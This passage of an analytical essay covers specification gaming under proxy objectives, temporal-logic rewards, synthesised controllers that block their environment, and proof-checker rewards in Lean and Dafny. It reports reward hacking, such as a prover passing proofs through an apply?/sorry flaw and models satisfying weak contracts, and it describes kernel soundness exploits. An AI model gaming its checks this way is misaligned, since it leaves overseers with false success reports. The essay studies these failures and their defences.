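The argument here depends mostly on the assumption about cost, which makes every good compete for the same budget. A vase in the cleaning robot's path fits the assumption, because going round it takes time that the robot could spend cleaning. The assumption fails for a picture high on the wall, because leaving it alone takes no time away from cleaning. It also fails for a factory where healthy workers produce more, because health, the omitted good, makes it easier to increase output, the measured one.

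The proof doesn't use true utility, so the theorem applies even when the proxy measures something separate from the goal. In one of Neth's examples, people care only about x and the proxy is y. If both use up resources, the optimiser drives x to its minimum, however well the two were correlated beforehand. The robot's camera might be such a proxy once the robot has found a way to make the floor look clean without cleaning it.

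### Does the omission make things worse?

Whether driving an omitted feature to its minimum is bad depends on how much the other features gain in exchange. In Neth's main example, true utility is x + y, where x is happiness and y is beauty. The feasible states satisfy 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, and neither feature can fall below zero. The best feasible state has about 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. The proxy is happiness alone, so the optimiser ends with about 4.25 of happiness and no beauty. The table adds a case with a much lower bound on beauty.

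| Starting state (happiness, beauty) | Lowest possible beauty | Utility at the start | Utility at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 0 | 6 | 4.25 |
| (2, 2) | 0 | 4 | 4.25 |
| (2, 2) | −10 | 4 | −5.7 |

From (3, 3), an optimiser that uses up the spare resources first will raise utility to about 6.6. It then starts to sacrifice beauty, and utility falls. From (2, 2), optimising the same proxy leaves utility slightly higher than it was at the start. In the last row, the optimiser gives up ten further units of beauty for about 0.07 units of happiness, because the proxy assigns no value to beauty.

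Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's condition for serious harm is *Compactness*. It requires that, for every level of utility, the set of states within the budget that reach at least that level is closed and bounded, even when the lower bounds are ignored. In effect, if one good keeps falling without limit, gains elsewhere cannot make up for it forever. They prove that Compactness holds exactly when, for every proxy that omits something and every level of utility, there is an omitted feature such that, if its lower bound is low enough, optimisation eventually pushes true utility down to that level or below.

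When the condition fails, an omission may be harmless. Suppose x + y can be at most 5, true utility is x + 2y, and the proxy is y. Replacing a unit of x with a unit of y raises true utility, because y contributes twice as much per unit. Maximising y therefore also maximises true utility, even though the proxy omits x.

Neth objects that Compactness doesn't guarantee any harm. The second row of the table satisfies it, and the proxy still does some good there, because beauty cannot fall below zero. Neth also objects that Compactness excludes any utility function with a floor. If we replace x + y with an S-shaped function of x + y that always lies between 0 and 1, the ranking of states stays the same and the optimiser ends in the same corner, but Compactness no longer holds. Only the second objection needs a qualification. Unlimited harm is impossible if utility has a floor, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell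 do need to exclude floors for their strongest conclusion, but not for the more modest one that utility falls.

Neth replaces Compactness with two conditions about balance. *Minimal Balance* holds if, in every feasible state where true utility is highest, at least one omitted feature is above its minimum. Optimising the proxy drives all the omitted features to their minimums, so it cannot reach any of these states when the condition holds. It can still raise true utility above its starting level, as it does from (2, 2).

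*Actual Balance* is a stronger condition. It holds if some omitted feature is above its minimum in the starting state, and every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the starting state. Optimising the proxy must then end in a state worse than the starting one. In the example, the condition holds at (3, 3), because no state without beauty has a utility above 4.25, but it fails at (2, 2).

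These conditions also require weaker assumptions about "true utility". Compactness depends on its numerical values, but Actual Balance needs only a ranking of states, and Neth allows that ranking to be incomplete. People who doubt that every pair of goods has an exchange rate can therefore still accept the argument.

The drawback is that assuming Actual Balance comes very close to assuming the conclusion. The theorem shows that the omitted feature ends at its minimum, and the condition adds that any such state is worse than the present. How often the condition is true remains in dispute. Neth's example is a university department that maximises its number of publications. It might reasonably accept slightly less significant papers in return for many more of them, but no number of minimally significant papers would make up for the lost significance.

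That is persuasive for an optimiser with enough control to push significance all the way down, but less so for a system with little influence over what its objective omits. Neth accepts that a lack of control might prevent the failure. The results also describe only where optimisation ends, not how soon things start to get worse. Neth expects the problem to matter more for AI systems than for individual people, because developers train AI systems with heavy optimisation and deploy them widely.

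Neth concludes that anyone who wants to maximise a function faces a dilemma, because nobody can write down a broad utility function that might capture everything that matters, and a narrow one that is easy to write down leaves things out. Defining the included features more precisely doesn't resolve this, since maximising even a very precise measure of happiness could eliminate beauty if the objective omits it.

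One reply is to do without an explicit objective. Decision theorists have proved that an agent whose preferences satisfy certain axioms, such as transitivity, behaves as if it were maximising some utility function. But the axioms don't restrict which function that is. Neth observes that an AI system could satisfy them all and still kill everyone.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest changing the proxy as optimisation proceeds. At each state, the designers work out how much true utility each feature adds relative to the resources it uses. They then build the proxy from the features that add the most and the least, and hold the others constant. Under Compactness, this converges on the best feasible state. However, the designers would have to measure every feature and its effect on true utility, and if they could do that, they would have little reason to use a proxy.

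## Does stating the goal in logic close the loopholes?

Engineers who verify hardware and software usually write requirements as logical formulas instead of assigning numbers to states. Their standard language is *linear temporal logic* (LTL), which Amir Pnueli introduced for this purpose in 1977. An LTL formula is true or false of a whole run of the system, and the logic treats each run as endless. An agent given a formula as its objective tries to maximise the probability that its run makes the formula true.

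### Always, eventually, again and again

A formula combines simple statements about the present state, such as *clean* or *open*, using "and", "or", "not" and operators about time, mainly G ("always") and F ("eventually"). *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) gives three classic control exercises as examples. Balancing a pole on a moving cart is G *up*. Driving a car to a goal is F *goal*. Swinging a pendulum up and keeping it there is F G *up*, which means that from some moment on, it is always up.

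Swapping the two letters gives G F *up*, which means that at every moment, the pendulum is up or will be up later. A pendulum that spins forever satisfies G F *up* because it keeps coming back up, but it doesn't satisfy F G *up* because it never stays there. An office that people use every day can't stay clean forever, so G F *clean* is a sensible goal for it and F G *clean* is not.

Even G F *clean* sets no deadline. A robot that cleans once a century satisfies it, as long as it never stops. F *clean* is looser still, and a robot can stay idle for any finite time without violating it. Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014) point out in *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* that if the event has not happened yet, we may not have waited long enough.

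### From a formula to a reward

Most learning algorithms need a reward, so designers usually translate the formula into one. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual steps. Software first turns the formula into an automaton, a simple machine that reads the run step by step and records progress on the task. The designers then run the automaton alongside the environment, so that the agent's state includes the states of both. Finally, they attach rewards to the steps between these combined states and apply an ordinary learning algorithm.

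A *reward machine* is an automaton of this kind with rewards attached. Suppose a robot has to visit the kitchen and then the bedroom. The machine needs three states:

| Machine state | Event | Next machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen not yet visited | Robot enters the kitchen | Kitchen visited | 0 |
| Kitchen visited | Robot enters the bedroom | Finished | 1 |
| Finished | Anything | Finished | 0 |

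All other events leave the machine in its current state and give no reward. A robot that goes straight to the bedroom therefore earns nothing. A reward that depends only on the room can't make this distinction, because the robot is in the same bedroom either way.

Toro Icarte and Klassen (2020) show in *Reward Machines* that reward machines can express sequences, loops and conditionals. The agent can also see the machine's structure, which helps it learn from fewer samples. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that a reward machine can express every objective that an ordinary reward can.

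The machine still needs a way to detect when the robot has entered the kitchen. Alur and colleagues assume a *labelling function* that gives the true statements for each state. On a real robot, the labels come from sensors, so covering the camera may cause *clean* to be labelled true when nothing has been cleaned. The logic determines how the statements combine over time, but it doesn't make the labels accurate.

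### What an ordinary reward cannot express

A *Markov reward* depends only on the current step. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), Abel and colleagues studied three kinds of task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of runs. For each kind, they found tasks that no Markov reward can express. They also gave efficient algorithms that construct a Markov reward for a given task or determine that none exists.

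For example, suppose a robot passes through two doorways and can keep left or right at each. Its owner wants it to choose the same side both times but doesn't mind which. Let the rewards at the first doorway be a(L) and a(R), and at the second b(L) and b(R). The two acceptable routes earn a(L) + b(L) and a(R) + b(R), while the two unacceptable ones earn a(L) + b(R) and a(R) + b(L). Both pairs add up to the same total, so the acceptable routes can't both earn more than the unacceptable ones. A reward machine solves this by storing the robot's first choice, so that the reward at the second doorway can depend on it.

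Memory does not solve every case. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* restates one of Abel and colleagues' counterexamples, in which two policies differ only in what they would do in a state neither ever reaches. Both policies produce the same runs, so neither a reward nor an LTL formula can rank one above the other.

Skalse and Abate's *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) examines three kinds of task: those with several objectives, those that involve attitudes to risk, and "modal" tasks, which concern what could happen as well as what does. "The robot must always be able to get back to its charger" is a modal task, because a robot can satisfy it without ever going back. Markovian rewards can't express this task. LTL can't either, because each LTL formula describes a single run.

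### What the translation loses

Translating a formula into a reward can also change which policy is best. Suppose the formula is F *delivered*, and the designers give a reward of 1 on delivery with a discount factor of 0.99. A slow route takes 200 steps but always delivers the parcel. A fast route delivers it after one step 90% of the time and otherwise loses it for good. The slow route is better by the formula because it always succeeds, but its discounted return is only about 0.13, compared with 0.89 for the fast route.

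A discount factor of 0.9999 would put the slow route ahead, but an even slower route would reverse the order again. Alur and colleagues prove that this problem is general by constructing an environment with known states and actions but unknown transition probabilities. For any rewards and discount factor the designers choose, some transition probabilities make a policy optimal for the reward but not for the "eventually" objective.

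Using the long-run average reward instead of a discounted sum gives an exact translation for "always" and "eventually", but not for "again and again". Alur and colleagues show that no single reward machine that reads only the labels can translate "again and again" correctly in every environment. Suppose one policy is certain to keep delivering forever, but very rarely, while another delivers often with 90% probability and otherwise never. The first is more likely to satisfy the formula, but if its deliveries are rare enough, the second earns a higher average reward.

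Other translations do preserve the best policy if the discount factor is close enough to 1, but how close depends on the unknown probabilities. Alur and colleagues left open whether any translation avoids this dependence. Designers who start from a formula may therefore end up training the agent on a proxy for it.

### Passing without doing the task

Logic also allows its own kind of gaming, because "if A then B" is true whenever A is false. For example, the requirement G (*request* → F *delivered*) means that every request is eventually followed by a delivery. A delivery system with a disconnected request button meets this requirement because nobody can make a request. Verification engineers call this *vacuous satisfaction*, and a similar problem arises in verified programs with preconditions that can never hold.

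To detect it, engineers change part of the formula and check the system again. Here, they can replace "F *delivered*" with a statement that is always false, so the new formula means "there is never a request". If the system still passes, the delivery clause made no difference to the original result, and someone should find out why.

Such a check works well for a system that passes by accident, such as one with a loose wire. But an agent that can reach the wire could also disconnect the button itself.

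### The robot that holds the door shut

*Reactive synthesis* builds controllers automatically from a formula. The controller is correct by construction, meaning that the method guarantees it satisfies the formula. Few controllers can succeed in every environment, so the formula usually has the form "if the environment meets these assumptions, the system meets these guarantees".

Suppose a robot must deliver parcels through a door that it cannot open. The designers assume that the door opens again and again, and write

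G F *open* → G F *delivered*.

There are four possible cases:

| | Robot delivers again and again | Robot eventually stops delivering |
|---|---|---|
| Door opens again and again | Satisfied | Violated |
| Door eventually stays shut | Satisfied | Satisfied |

A robot that leans on the door for ever is in the bottom right-hand cell. The assumption is false, so the formula is true, even though the robot never delivers anything.

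A robot that makes its deliveries honestly also satisfies the formula, so a synthesis tool has no basis for choosing it over one that holds the door shut. If honest delivery can fail, an optimiser should hold the door shut. Suppose honest deliveries carry a 1% chance that the robot breaks down permanently while the door goes on opening. The honest policy then satisfies the formula with a probability of 99%, whereas holding the door shut satisfies it with certainty.

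Real tools produce controllers like this. *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, 2019) describes a robot that shares a six-cell maze with a moving obstacle. The robot has to visit two corners again and again. The designers assume that the obstacle will keep visiting the other two corners, so it can't block the middle forever. The synthesis tool slugs produced a controller that waits for the obstacle to leave its starting corner, then moves the robot into that corner and keeps it there. The obstacle can never return, so the assumption fails and the controller satisfies the specification without the robot doing its job.

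The standard algorithm returned a blocking controller for every maze size that Majumdar and colleagues tried. The fault lay entirely in the specification, since there was no learning and no reward signal to corrupt. The designers meant "do your job while the other robot does its own", but their formula left out the part about the other robot.

Bloem and colleagues compare this to a football coach who promises to win a match provided that no player gets injured, and then injures one in the last few minutes. They also describe a case where the environment breaks the assumption. A flight control system has to work correctly as long as fewer than 100 planes arrive at once. If 100 arrive, the assumption is false, and the formula allows the system to stop serving planes altogether.

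### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest repair is to replace "if" with "and", so that the robot must ensure both that the door opens and the parcels arrive. The robot can't guarantee this, because somebody else might lock the door, so a synthesis tool would report that no controller can meet the requirement.

Another option is to allow only assumptions that the environment can fulfil whatever the system does. *Planning and Synthesis Under Assumptions* (2018) includes this requirement in its definition of an environment assumption, so the system can't break one. The door would fail this test if the robot is strong enough to hold it shut, so the designers would need a stronger door. Majumdar and colleagues made a similar change to their maze by letting the obstacle move two steps at a time and jump over the robot. The standard algorithm then returned controllers that completed the task.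 But Bloem and colleagues consider the condition rather strong, and many useful assumptions won't meet it.

Majumdar and colleagues address this by requiring the controller to be *non-conflicting*, which means that at every point in a run, the environment must still have some way of meeting its assumptions. The robot may then lean on the door for a while, but it must never reach a position from which the door can't open again. Like the robot's access to its charger, this is a requirement about what could happen, so no LTL formula can express it and the algorithm has to enforce it separately.

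In the maze experiments, this algorithm was about ten times slower than the standard one and produced larger controllers. For a maze with 20 rows, the standard algorithm took 21 seconds to find a blocking controller with 64 states, and the new one took 201 seconds to find an honest controller with 5,799 states. Much of the difference in size arises because blocking is an easier task. When blocking was impossible, the standard algorithm's controller for the same maze had 3,926 states and the new algorithm's had 6,000.

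The requirement also assumes a very flexible environment. If the other robot has to recharge in one corner before going to the next, the controller might leave open only a path that skips the charger. The controller is then formally non-conflicting but still blocks the real robot.

Bloem and colleagues list four things a good controller should do: meet its guarantees when the assumptions about its environment hold, do as well as possible when they don't, keep trying when success isn't certain, and help the environment meet those assumptions. None of the 11 approaches they compared in 2014 does all four.

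### Learning a formula from finite experience

Unlike a synthesis tool, which starts with a model of the environment, a learning agent has to discover how the environment behaves. This makes it hard to guarantee that the agent will learn a good policy, even if the formula is right.

The usual standard is *probably approximately correct* (PAC) learning. The designers choose a margin of error ε and a probability of failure δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm must produce a policy whose chance of satisfying the formula is within ε of the best possible. In Yang and colleagues' version, the number of samples may grow only polynomially with 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions. The same bound must hold in every finite environment, whatever its transition probabilities.

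Yang and colleagues prove that an LTL formula is learnable in this sense if and only if it is *finitary*, meaning that some fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether it is true. "The pole stays up for 100 steps" is finitary, but formulas with "always", "eventually" or "again and again" generally are not.

Their proof uses pairs of environments that are hard to tell apart. For example, an agent might face two buttons. Each press of the good button has a probability p of taking the agent to the goal, and each press of the bad one has the same probability of dropping it into a pit forever. Otherwise, nothing happens. An agent that always presses the good button eventually reaches the goal with certainty, but until a press has some effect, the agent can only guess which button is good.

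To fail no more than a proportion δ of the time, the agent needs at least

N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

samples. For δ = 10%, that is about 160 presses if p is one in a hundred, and about 1.6 million if p is one in a million. Since p could be smaller still, no number of presses fixed in advance is enough. Yang and colleagues also tested several existing algorithms and found that they needed many more samples as p fell.

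Discounted rewards avoid this problem because they give little weight to the distant future. With a discount factor of 0.99 and p at one in a million, even the good button has an expected return of only about 0.0001, so choosing the bad one barely lowers the return. But discounting the distant future also made the fast, unreliable delivery route look better than the slow one.

Alur and colleagues independently proved a similar result for "always" and "eventually". They explain that tiny errors in the agent's estimates can completely change whether a goal appears to be met. A robot with no chance of falling at any step is certain to satisfy "never fall", but if the chance is one in a million at every step, it is certain to fall eventually.

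These are worst-case results, so they don't show that learning usually fails. Yang and colleagues list several ways around them. If the designers know the smallest transition probability that can occur, a guarantee is possible again. They can also accept a weaker guarantee or add a deadline to the formula. "Deliver within 1,000 steps" is finitary, and it also rules out a robot that delivers once a century. But the robot can still satisfy "if the door opens within the next 500 steps, deliver within 1,000" by holding the door shut.

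### Shields

Knowledge of the environment can also protect an agent while it learns. A *shield* is a program that uses this knowledge to block any action by the agent that could lead it to violate a safety formula, such as "never fall down the stairs".

To build a shield, designers start with the states that violate the formula. They add every state from which the environment could force a violation whatever the agent does, and repeat until there are no more to add. The shield then allows only actions that are certain to keep the agent out of these states. The agent can choose any of the allowed actions and can learn from an ordinary reward.

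To build this kind of shield, designers need to know everything relevant to safety that could happen next, but not the exact probabilities. If they model the robot as moving at most one cell per step, the shield will let it stand beside the stairs, but on a wet floor the robot might slide two cells and fall. The shield also depends on sensors to determine the current state.

A shield can't make the robot deliver anything, since a robot that never moves is perfectly safe. It could enforce a rule such as "never hold the door shut for more than ten seconds", which would stop the robot from leaning on the door forever, but the robot could still park a trolley against the door.

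## What happens when a proof checker gives the reward?

A shield can fail because a sensor is wrong or because something happens that its designers left out of their model. Pure mathematics avoids both problems, because a proof is a text whose validity depends only on the text itself and the rules of logic. A proof checker can therefore test directly whether the formal objective, a valid proof of a given theorem, has been met, whereas the cleaning robot had to estimate the dust through a camera. Mathematics is thus where an exact objective should be most likely to prevent gaming.

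Developers already use proof checkers to train mathematical AI systems. The model writes a proof and earns the reward if the checker accepts it. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026) says this method underlies DeepSeek's theorem-proving models and AlphaProof, the Google DeepMind system that reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad.

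### What the kernel certifies

Much of this work uses Lean, a programming language in which people can also state and prove theorems. Users write most proofs with *tactics*, small programs that fill in steps. Lean expands the result into a complete proof, and its kernel checks every step. A faulty tactic should do no harm, because the kernel rejects any bad step.

When the kernel accepts a proof, it certifies that the formal statement follows from the axioms the proof uses. An *axiom* is a statement that Lean accepts without proof. If a problem file includes the theorem to be proved as an axiom, a solver can cite that axiom, and the kernel will correctly accept the proof.

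In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) trace the steps from a problem's English wording to a model's published score and point out that the kernel operates at only one of them. It doesn't check that the English problem is sound, that the Lean statement means the same thing, or that the scoring software reads the verdict correctly. A mistranslated statement creates a specification gap, while a faulty kernel or scoring program creates a measurement gap.

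### Statements that mean something else

Ammanamanchi and colleagues audited five widely used collections of Lean problems and their forks, 13 versions in all. Their automatic checkers produced 4,833 findings, most of them warnings that may be harmless, such as a division where nothing visibly rules out a zero divisor. But 398 findings (399 in one place in the paper) come with a machine-checkable certificate that something is wrong, such as a counterexample or a contradiction among the hypotheses. These counts are not error rates, because the forks repeat many of the same problems and one collection, ProverBench, accounts for 208 of the 398.

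A missing hypothesis can make a theorem false. Contestants at the 1991 Asian Pacific Mathematics Olympiad had to prove that if the midpoint of every pair among 997 points in the plane is coloured red, there are at least 1,991 red points. An early Lean version in the collection CombiBench left out the condition that the 997 points are distinct. They could then all be in the same place, giving a single red point, so no valid proof exists.

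Contradictory hypotheses have the opposite effect, because they make a theorem trivial to prove. Another CombiBench problem asks for a proof that, if an infinite repeating word made of the letters *a* and *b* has a minimal period N greater than 2ⁿ, at least n words of a certain kind exist. The Lean version expressed minimality as "no number smaller than N is a period". But zero is smaller than N, and every word has period zero, because shifting a word by zero places leaves it unchanged. No word can meet the condition, so the hypotheses are contradictory, and anything follows from a contradiction. A model can therefore prove the theorem without doing any combinatorics, much as the delivery system with the disconnected request button met its requirement without delivering anything.

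Zero causes the same trouble in FormalMath, the largest of the collections. In one problem, the terms of a sequence indexed by the divisors of n add up to 2ⁿ for every positive integer n. The Lean version also allows n to be zero. Lean's mathematical library defines the set of divisors of zero as empty, so the sum is 0. Since 2⁰ is 1, the hypothesis requires 0 to equal 1.

Some errors are almost invisible because the formula looks right. In Lean, dividing by zero gives zero, and so does subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one. A FormalMath problem defines M as the set of numbers a² + 1 and N as the set of numbers b² − 4b + 5, where a and b are positive integers, and asks for a proof that N contains all of M and more. The Lean version uses natural numbers throughout.

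| b | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b² − 4b + 5 in ordinary arithmetic | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| The same formula in Lean's natural numbers | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 |

M consists of 2, 5, 10, 17 and so on. In ordinary arithmetic, N contains all of these and also 1. In Lean, N contains neither 1 nor 2, so M contains N, which is the reverse of the inclusion in the statement.

Some of these errors make a statement false, which prevents honest success but doesn't invite gaming. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 defective statements that neither DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B nor Kimina-Prover-8B had been able to prove. After the corrections, DeepSeek-Prover proved three and Kimina-Prover proved two. Statements that are too weak inflate scores. For example, a 1983 Olympiad problem requires proving an inequality about triangles and finding when equality holds, but some Lean versions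 require only the inequality. The researchers also tested models on ProofNet, a collection of undergraduate exercises, and found lower pass rates on a version that repaired the weakened statements.

The same thing has happened with research problems. Aristotle, a theorem prover from the company Harmonic, proved a version of problem 124 in a database of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. That version was weaker than the one Erdős intended, and nobody noticed the mistranslation until the trivial proof appeared. Like the CoastRunners boat, Aristotle found an easy way to meet the objective it was given, without corrupting anything.

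False statements may still do some harm in training. As with the altered tests in ImpossibleBench, a model can earn the reward for a false statement only through a flaw in the checking. If such flaws exist, more of the reward can come from them as the number of false statements in the training set grows.

### Success without a proof

At least three of DeepSeek-Prover-V2's supposed proofs relied on a flaw of this kind. They used a tactic called `apply?`, which searches Lean's library for a fact that would complete the current step. In the version of Lean involved, `apply?` could fill the gap with `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. Lean normally warns when a theorem depends on `sorry`, but these proofs also triggered an error that made Lean stop before it issued the warning or sent the theorem to the kernel. Lean reported no error, so the attempts looked successful.

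One of the three was an answer to a problem from the 2005 Putnam competition. The problem is to prove that if an n-by-n grid of 1s and −1s with mutually orthogonal rows contains an a-by-b block of 1s, then ab ≤ n. The model's answer converts ab and n into cardinals, which measure the sizes of sets, and then converts them back. It uses `apply?` for the step between, which amounts to the whole problem. The conversion adds nothing mathematically, but it triggers the technical error.

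The kernel never received the proof, so the flaw was in the software around it. Lean's developers fixed the flaw in version 4.20.0. A scoring program could also have caught the problem by checking in Lean, after each attempt, whether the theorem now existed and which axioms it depended on.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues conclude that provers trained by reinforcement learning "will find and exploit any verification loophole that increases reward". Three proofs are weak evidence for a claim about "any" loophole, and finished proofs can't show how the model came to write them. However, the model's answer to a 2007 Putnam problem contains the same combination of cardinals and `apply?`, which looks more like a learned trick than an accident.

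### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, having used AI assistance to produce it in Lean. It contained no `sorry`, and the kernel accepted it. The conjecture, which nobody has proved, is that every positive whole number eventually leads to 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd.

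Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the exploit to a short proof of `False`, from which every other statement follows, and reported it to Lean's developers. According to their postmortem, quoted at length by the forum user skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the bug was in how the kernel handled data types whose definitions refer to themselves inside another type. The kernel generates an auxiliary type for each such definition. A data type can also take parameters, as a list type takes the type of its elements. If the data never used a parameter, that parameter disappeared from the auxiliary type, and the kernel never checked the expression supplied for it. Someone could supply an invalid expression and use it to derive a contradiction.

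Lean's ordinary front end does check that expression. The exploit bypassed the front end with a program that ran inside Lean and sent the definition straight to the kernel. The developers classify the bug as an implementation error, not a flaw in Lean's underlying theory.

The exploit appears to have been a researcher's deliberate demonstration, and Lean's developers do not describe it as an AI cheating its checker. In the Lean (2026) release notes of 28 July, they credit Kumar with discovering the bug and demonstrating how one proof could exploit it together with an unrelated bug in a second checker, nanoda. According to the postmortem, the expression that Lean's kernel skipped was chosen to get past an old version of nanoda. The developers don't say what Kumar asked the AI to do or how much of the exploit the AI came up with, and they do not mention a model seeking a reward. Kumar believes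 it was a coincidence that the nanoda bug had been reported shortly before, but he can't rule out that the model had seen the report.

People using AI to search for bugs found several others that summer. On 22 July, the Lean developers fixed a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin had found with help from GPT-5.6 Sol. In August, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used the company's internal models to find another, and an OpenAI agent then built two exploits for it.

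The bug that Selsam reported shows how a kernel can go wrong even if each check is sound. The kernel often has to check whether two expressions are equal by definition. Its method never declares unequal expressions equal, but it sometimes fails to recognise a true equality. To save time, the kernel stored earlier results and chained them: if A equals B and B equals C, then A equals C. It could therefore reject "A equals C" when checking it directly but accept it after checking the other two equalities. With a carefully constructed definition, this dependence on the order of checks made it possible to derive a contradiction. The repaired kernel stores each result separately and no longer chains them.

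Searching for these bugs at a security researcher's request is not reward hacking, but a system that can find them could presumably also do so without being asked when training rewards accepted proofs.

### How to make the checker harder to fool

Lean's developers recommend checking untrusted proofs with a tool called *comparator*. Someone the user trusts writes a challenge file that states the theorem, and the solver supplies a separate solution file. Comparator builds the solution in a sandbox, confirms that its theorem matches the one in the challenge file, checks that the proof uses only permitted axioms, and has the kernel verify the proof.

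The separation matters because a Lean file can run programs while Lean is processing it, so a hostile file could interfere with the process meant to check it. Exploiting the July bug that Hulin found required a hostile program in the same process as the kernel, so the bug did not affect comparator users. The Collatz bug did affect them, because the invalid definition remained after the export to a separate check.

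The list of permitted axioms blocks more obvious shortcuts, such as adding the theorem as an axiom or leaving a `sorry` in the proof. The rules also exclude `native_decide`, a tactic that settles a question by running compiled code and trusting the answer. Allowing it means trusting Lean's whole compiler as well as its small kernel, and Ammanamanchi and colleagues report that compiler bugs have led to proofs of `False`.

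Comparator can also run a second kernel. A Lean presentation from June 2026 lists the official kernel, written in C++, and alternatives including nanoda and nanobruijn, written in Rust, and lean4lean, written in Lean itself. A bogus proof then has to fool each kernel the user runs. The developers' release notes record how nanoda dealt with four of the summer's bugs in the official system:

| Bug in the official system | Fix released | Did nanoda catch it? |
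|---|---|---|
| Unchecked parameter (the Collatz bug) | 28 July | Yes, but an older version accepted the Collatz proof through a bug of its own |
| Faulty test of whether an expression is a proposition | 21 August | No |
| Chained answers about equality | 21 August | Yes |
| Overflowing memory counter | 21 August | Not affected |

A second kernel helps most when it does not repeat the first one's mistakes. Lean4lean shared the Collatz bug because its code for handling data types was ported from the official kernel. Nanoda is an independent implementation, yet it accepted another bogus proof because it shared a faulty test with the official kernel. The Lean developers believe that lean4lean does not have this second bug, so a user who ran all three kernels would probably have rejected both proofs.

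The developers pushed a fix for the Collatz bug one hour after Gopinathan's report, and it reached users the same day. The Lean release of 10 August listed further repairs, including a fix for another soundness bug that had affected comparator users. A mathematician with a suspicious proof can wait for the repair and check again. But if a model in training discovers a bug before anyone else does, it may receive thousands of rewards for using it, and a later repair will not undo what the model has learned. Developers can recheck old proofs with a new kernel, but they then have to decide what to do with a model trained on the bad ones.

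Even if the kernel were perfect, the software around it could still have bugs. In September 2026, the security company Trail of Bits showed Lean displaying its tick marks beside a nonsensical proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) traces the flaw to a low-level function that cuts pieces out of strings of text, not to a soundness bug in the kernel. The company came across the flaw while testing a code review method with GPT-5.6.

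### Programs that meet their contracts

Proof checkers can also reward a model for writing software. In the programming language Dafny, each function can have a *contract* made up of preconditions, which its inputs must satisfy, and postconditions, which its result must satisfy. Dafny's verifier tries to prove automatically that the program meets the contract for every permitted input, whereas ordinary tests can check only a sample of inputs.

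Tan trained open-source language models to write Dafny programs and rewarded them when the verifier accepted the result. In the initial experiments, the score rose from 2.2% to 58.1%. But some of the accepted programs came from what Tan calls *specification hacking*, in which the models had learned to satisfy weak contracts without implementing the solution that the task described.

When a contract is weak enough, very simple code can game it. If the contract for a function that counts errors requires only that the result is not negative, then "return 0" satisfies it for every input. The verifier accepts this code because the proof is valid.

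Sorting a list shows how a contract can close such loopholes one at a time:

| What the contract requires of the output | A program that satisfies it without sorting |
|---|---|
| It is in ascending order | Return an empty list |
| It is in ascending order and as long as the input | Return a list of zeros of the right length |
| It is in ascending order and contains the same items, each as often as in the input | None |

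The last contract determines the right output for every input, so any program that meets it sorts the list correctly. This is a success for formal objectives, and a finite set of tests could not guarantee it. The contract does not limit running time or memory use, so a correct program might still be too slow to use.

Tan then removed tasks with incomplete or exploitable contracts, and let the models see the verifier's error messages and try again. On the remaining tasks, the pass rate rose from 9.7% to 31.1%. This gain of about 21 percentage points is much smaller than the original gain of 56, but the comparison is rough because the tasks and the training method both changed. We also can't tell from the difference what share of the earlier successes were empty. The experiment does show that a score based on valid proofs can rise steeply while part of the increase comes from programs that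 nobody wanted.

Contracts can be weak even when they look impressive. The June Lean presentation describes a general-purpose AI that converted zlib, a widely used compression library written in C, into Lean and proved the code correct. The theorem on the slide states that compressing any data and then decompressing it returns the original, if the data is within a chosen size limit. This property is important for a compression program, but two functions that simply copied the data would also satisfy it without compressing anything. The converted library also passed zlib's test suite, which can check things the theorem leaves out.

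A proof also covers only the code it is about. *who watches the watchers* describes an attempt to break lean-zip, a compression library written in Lean, by feeding it large numbers of malformed files. This turned up two bugs that a theorem about compressing and decompressing data does not rule out. The first was in the part of lean-zip that opens archives, which used the size written in the file without checking it, so a malicious archive could crash the program. The second was in Lean's own *runtime*, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses. A 156-byte ZIP file could make the runtime write far past the end of a 23-byte buffer.

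Sometimes the proof is about a separate description of the program, not the code that runs. Tan gives the example of Cedar, a language for access rules from Amazon's cloud division. Cedar has a formal specification in Lean, but customers use a version written in Rust. Amazon's engineers test the Rust program extensively against the specification, so the evidence that the two match comes from tests rather than a proof.

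### Contracts that give away the answer

A specification can also make a task too easy by revealing the solution. If a contract defines the correct result with a function that the program can run, the program can call that function. Its output will be correct, like the repairs that Claude copied from project histories, but the model has not shown that it can write the program itself.

Lean problem files can have a similar leak. They often have `sorry` where the solution should go, which makes Lean treat the unproved statement as proved. A later proof in the same environment could then cite the statement instead of proving it. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend the keyword `proof_wanted` instead, which displays the statement without letting later proofs cite it.

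Problems that ask for an answer are harder to protect. The 2007 Putnam problem asks how many pairs of polynomials satisfy a certain equation. The Lean version states that the number is 2ⁿ⁺¹ and asks for a proof, so the model doesn't have to find the answer. If the answer were left blank, the model could define it as "the number of pairs of polynomials that satisfy the equation", and the proof would be trivial. According to Lean's documentation, comparator allows challenges with definitions for the solver to fill in, so this kind of problem can be posed, but somebody then has to judge whether the solver's definition counts as an answer.

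### Checking the specification

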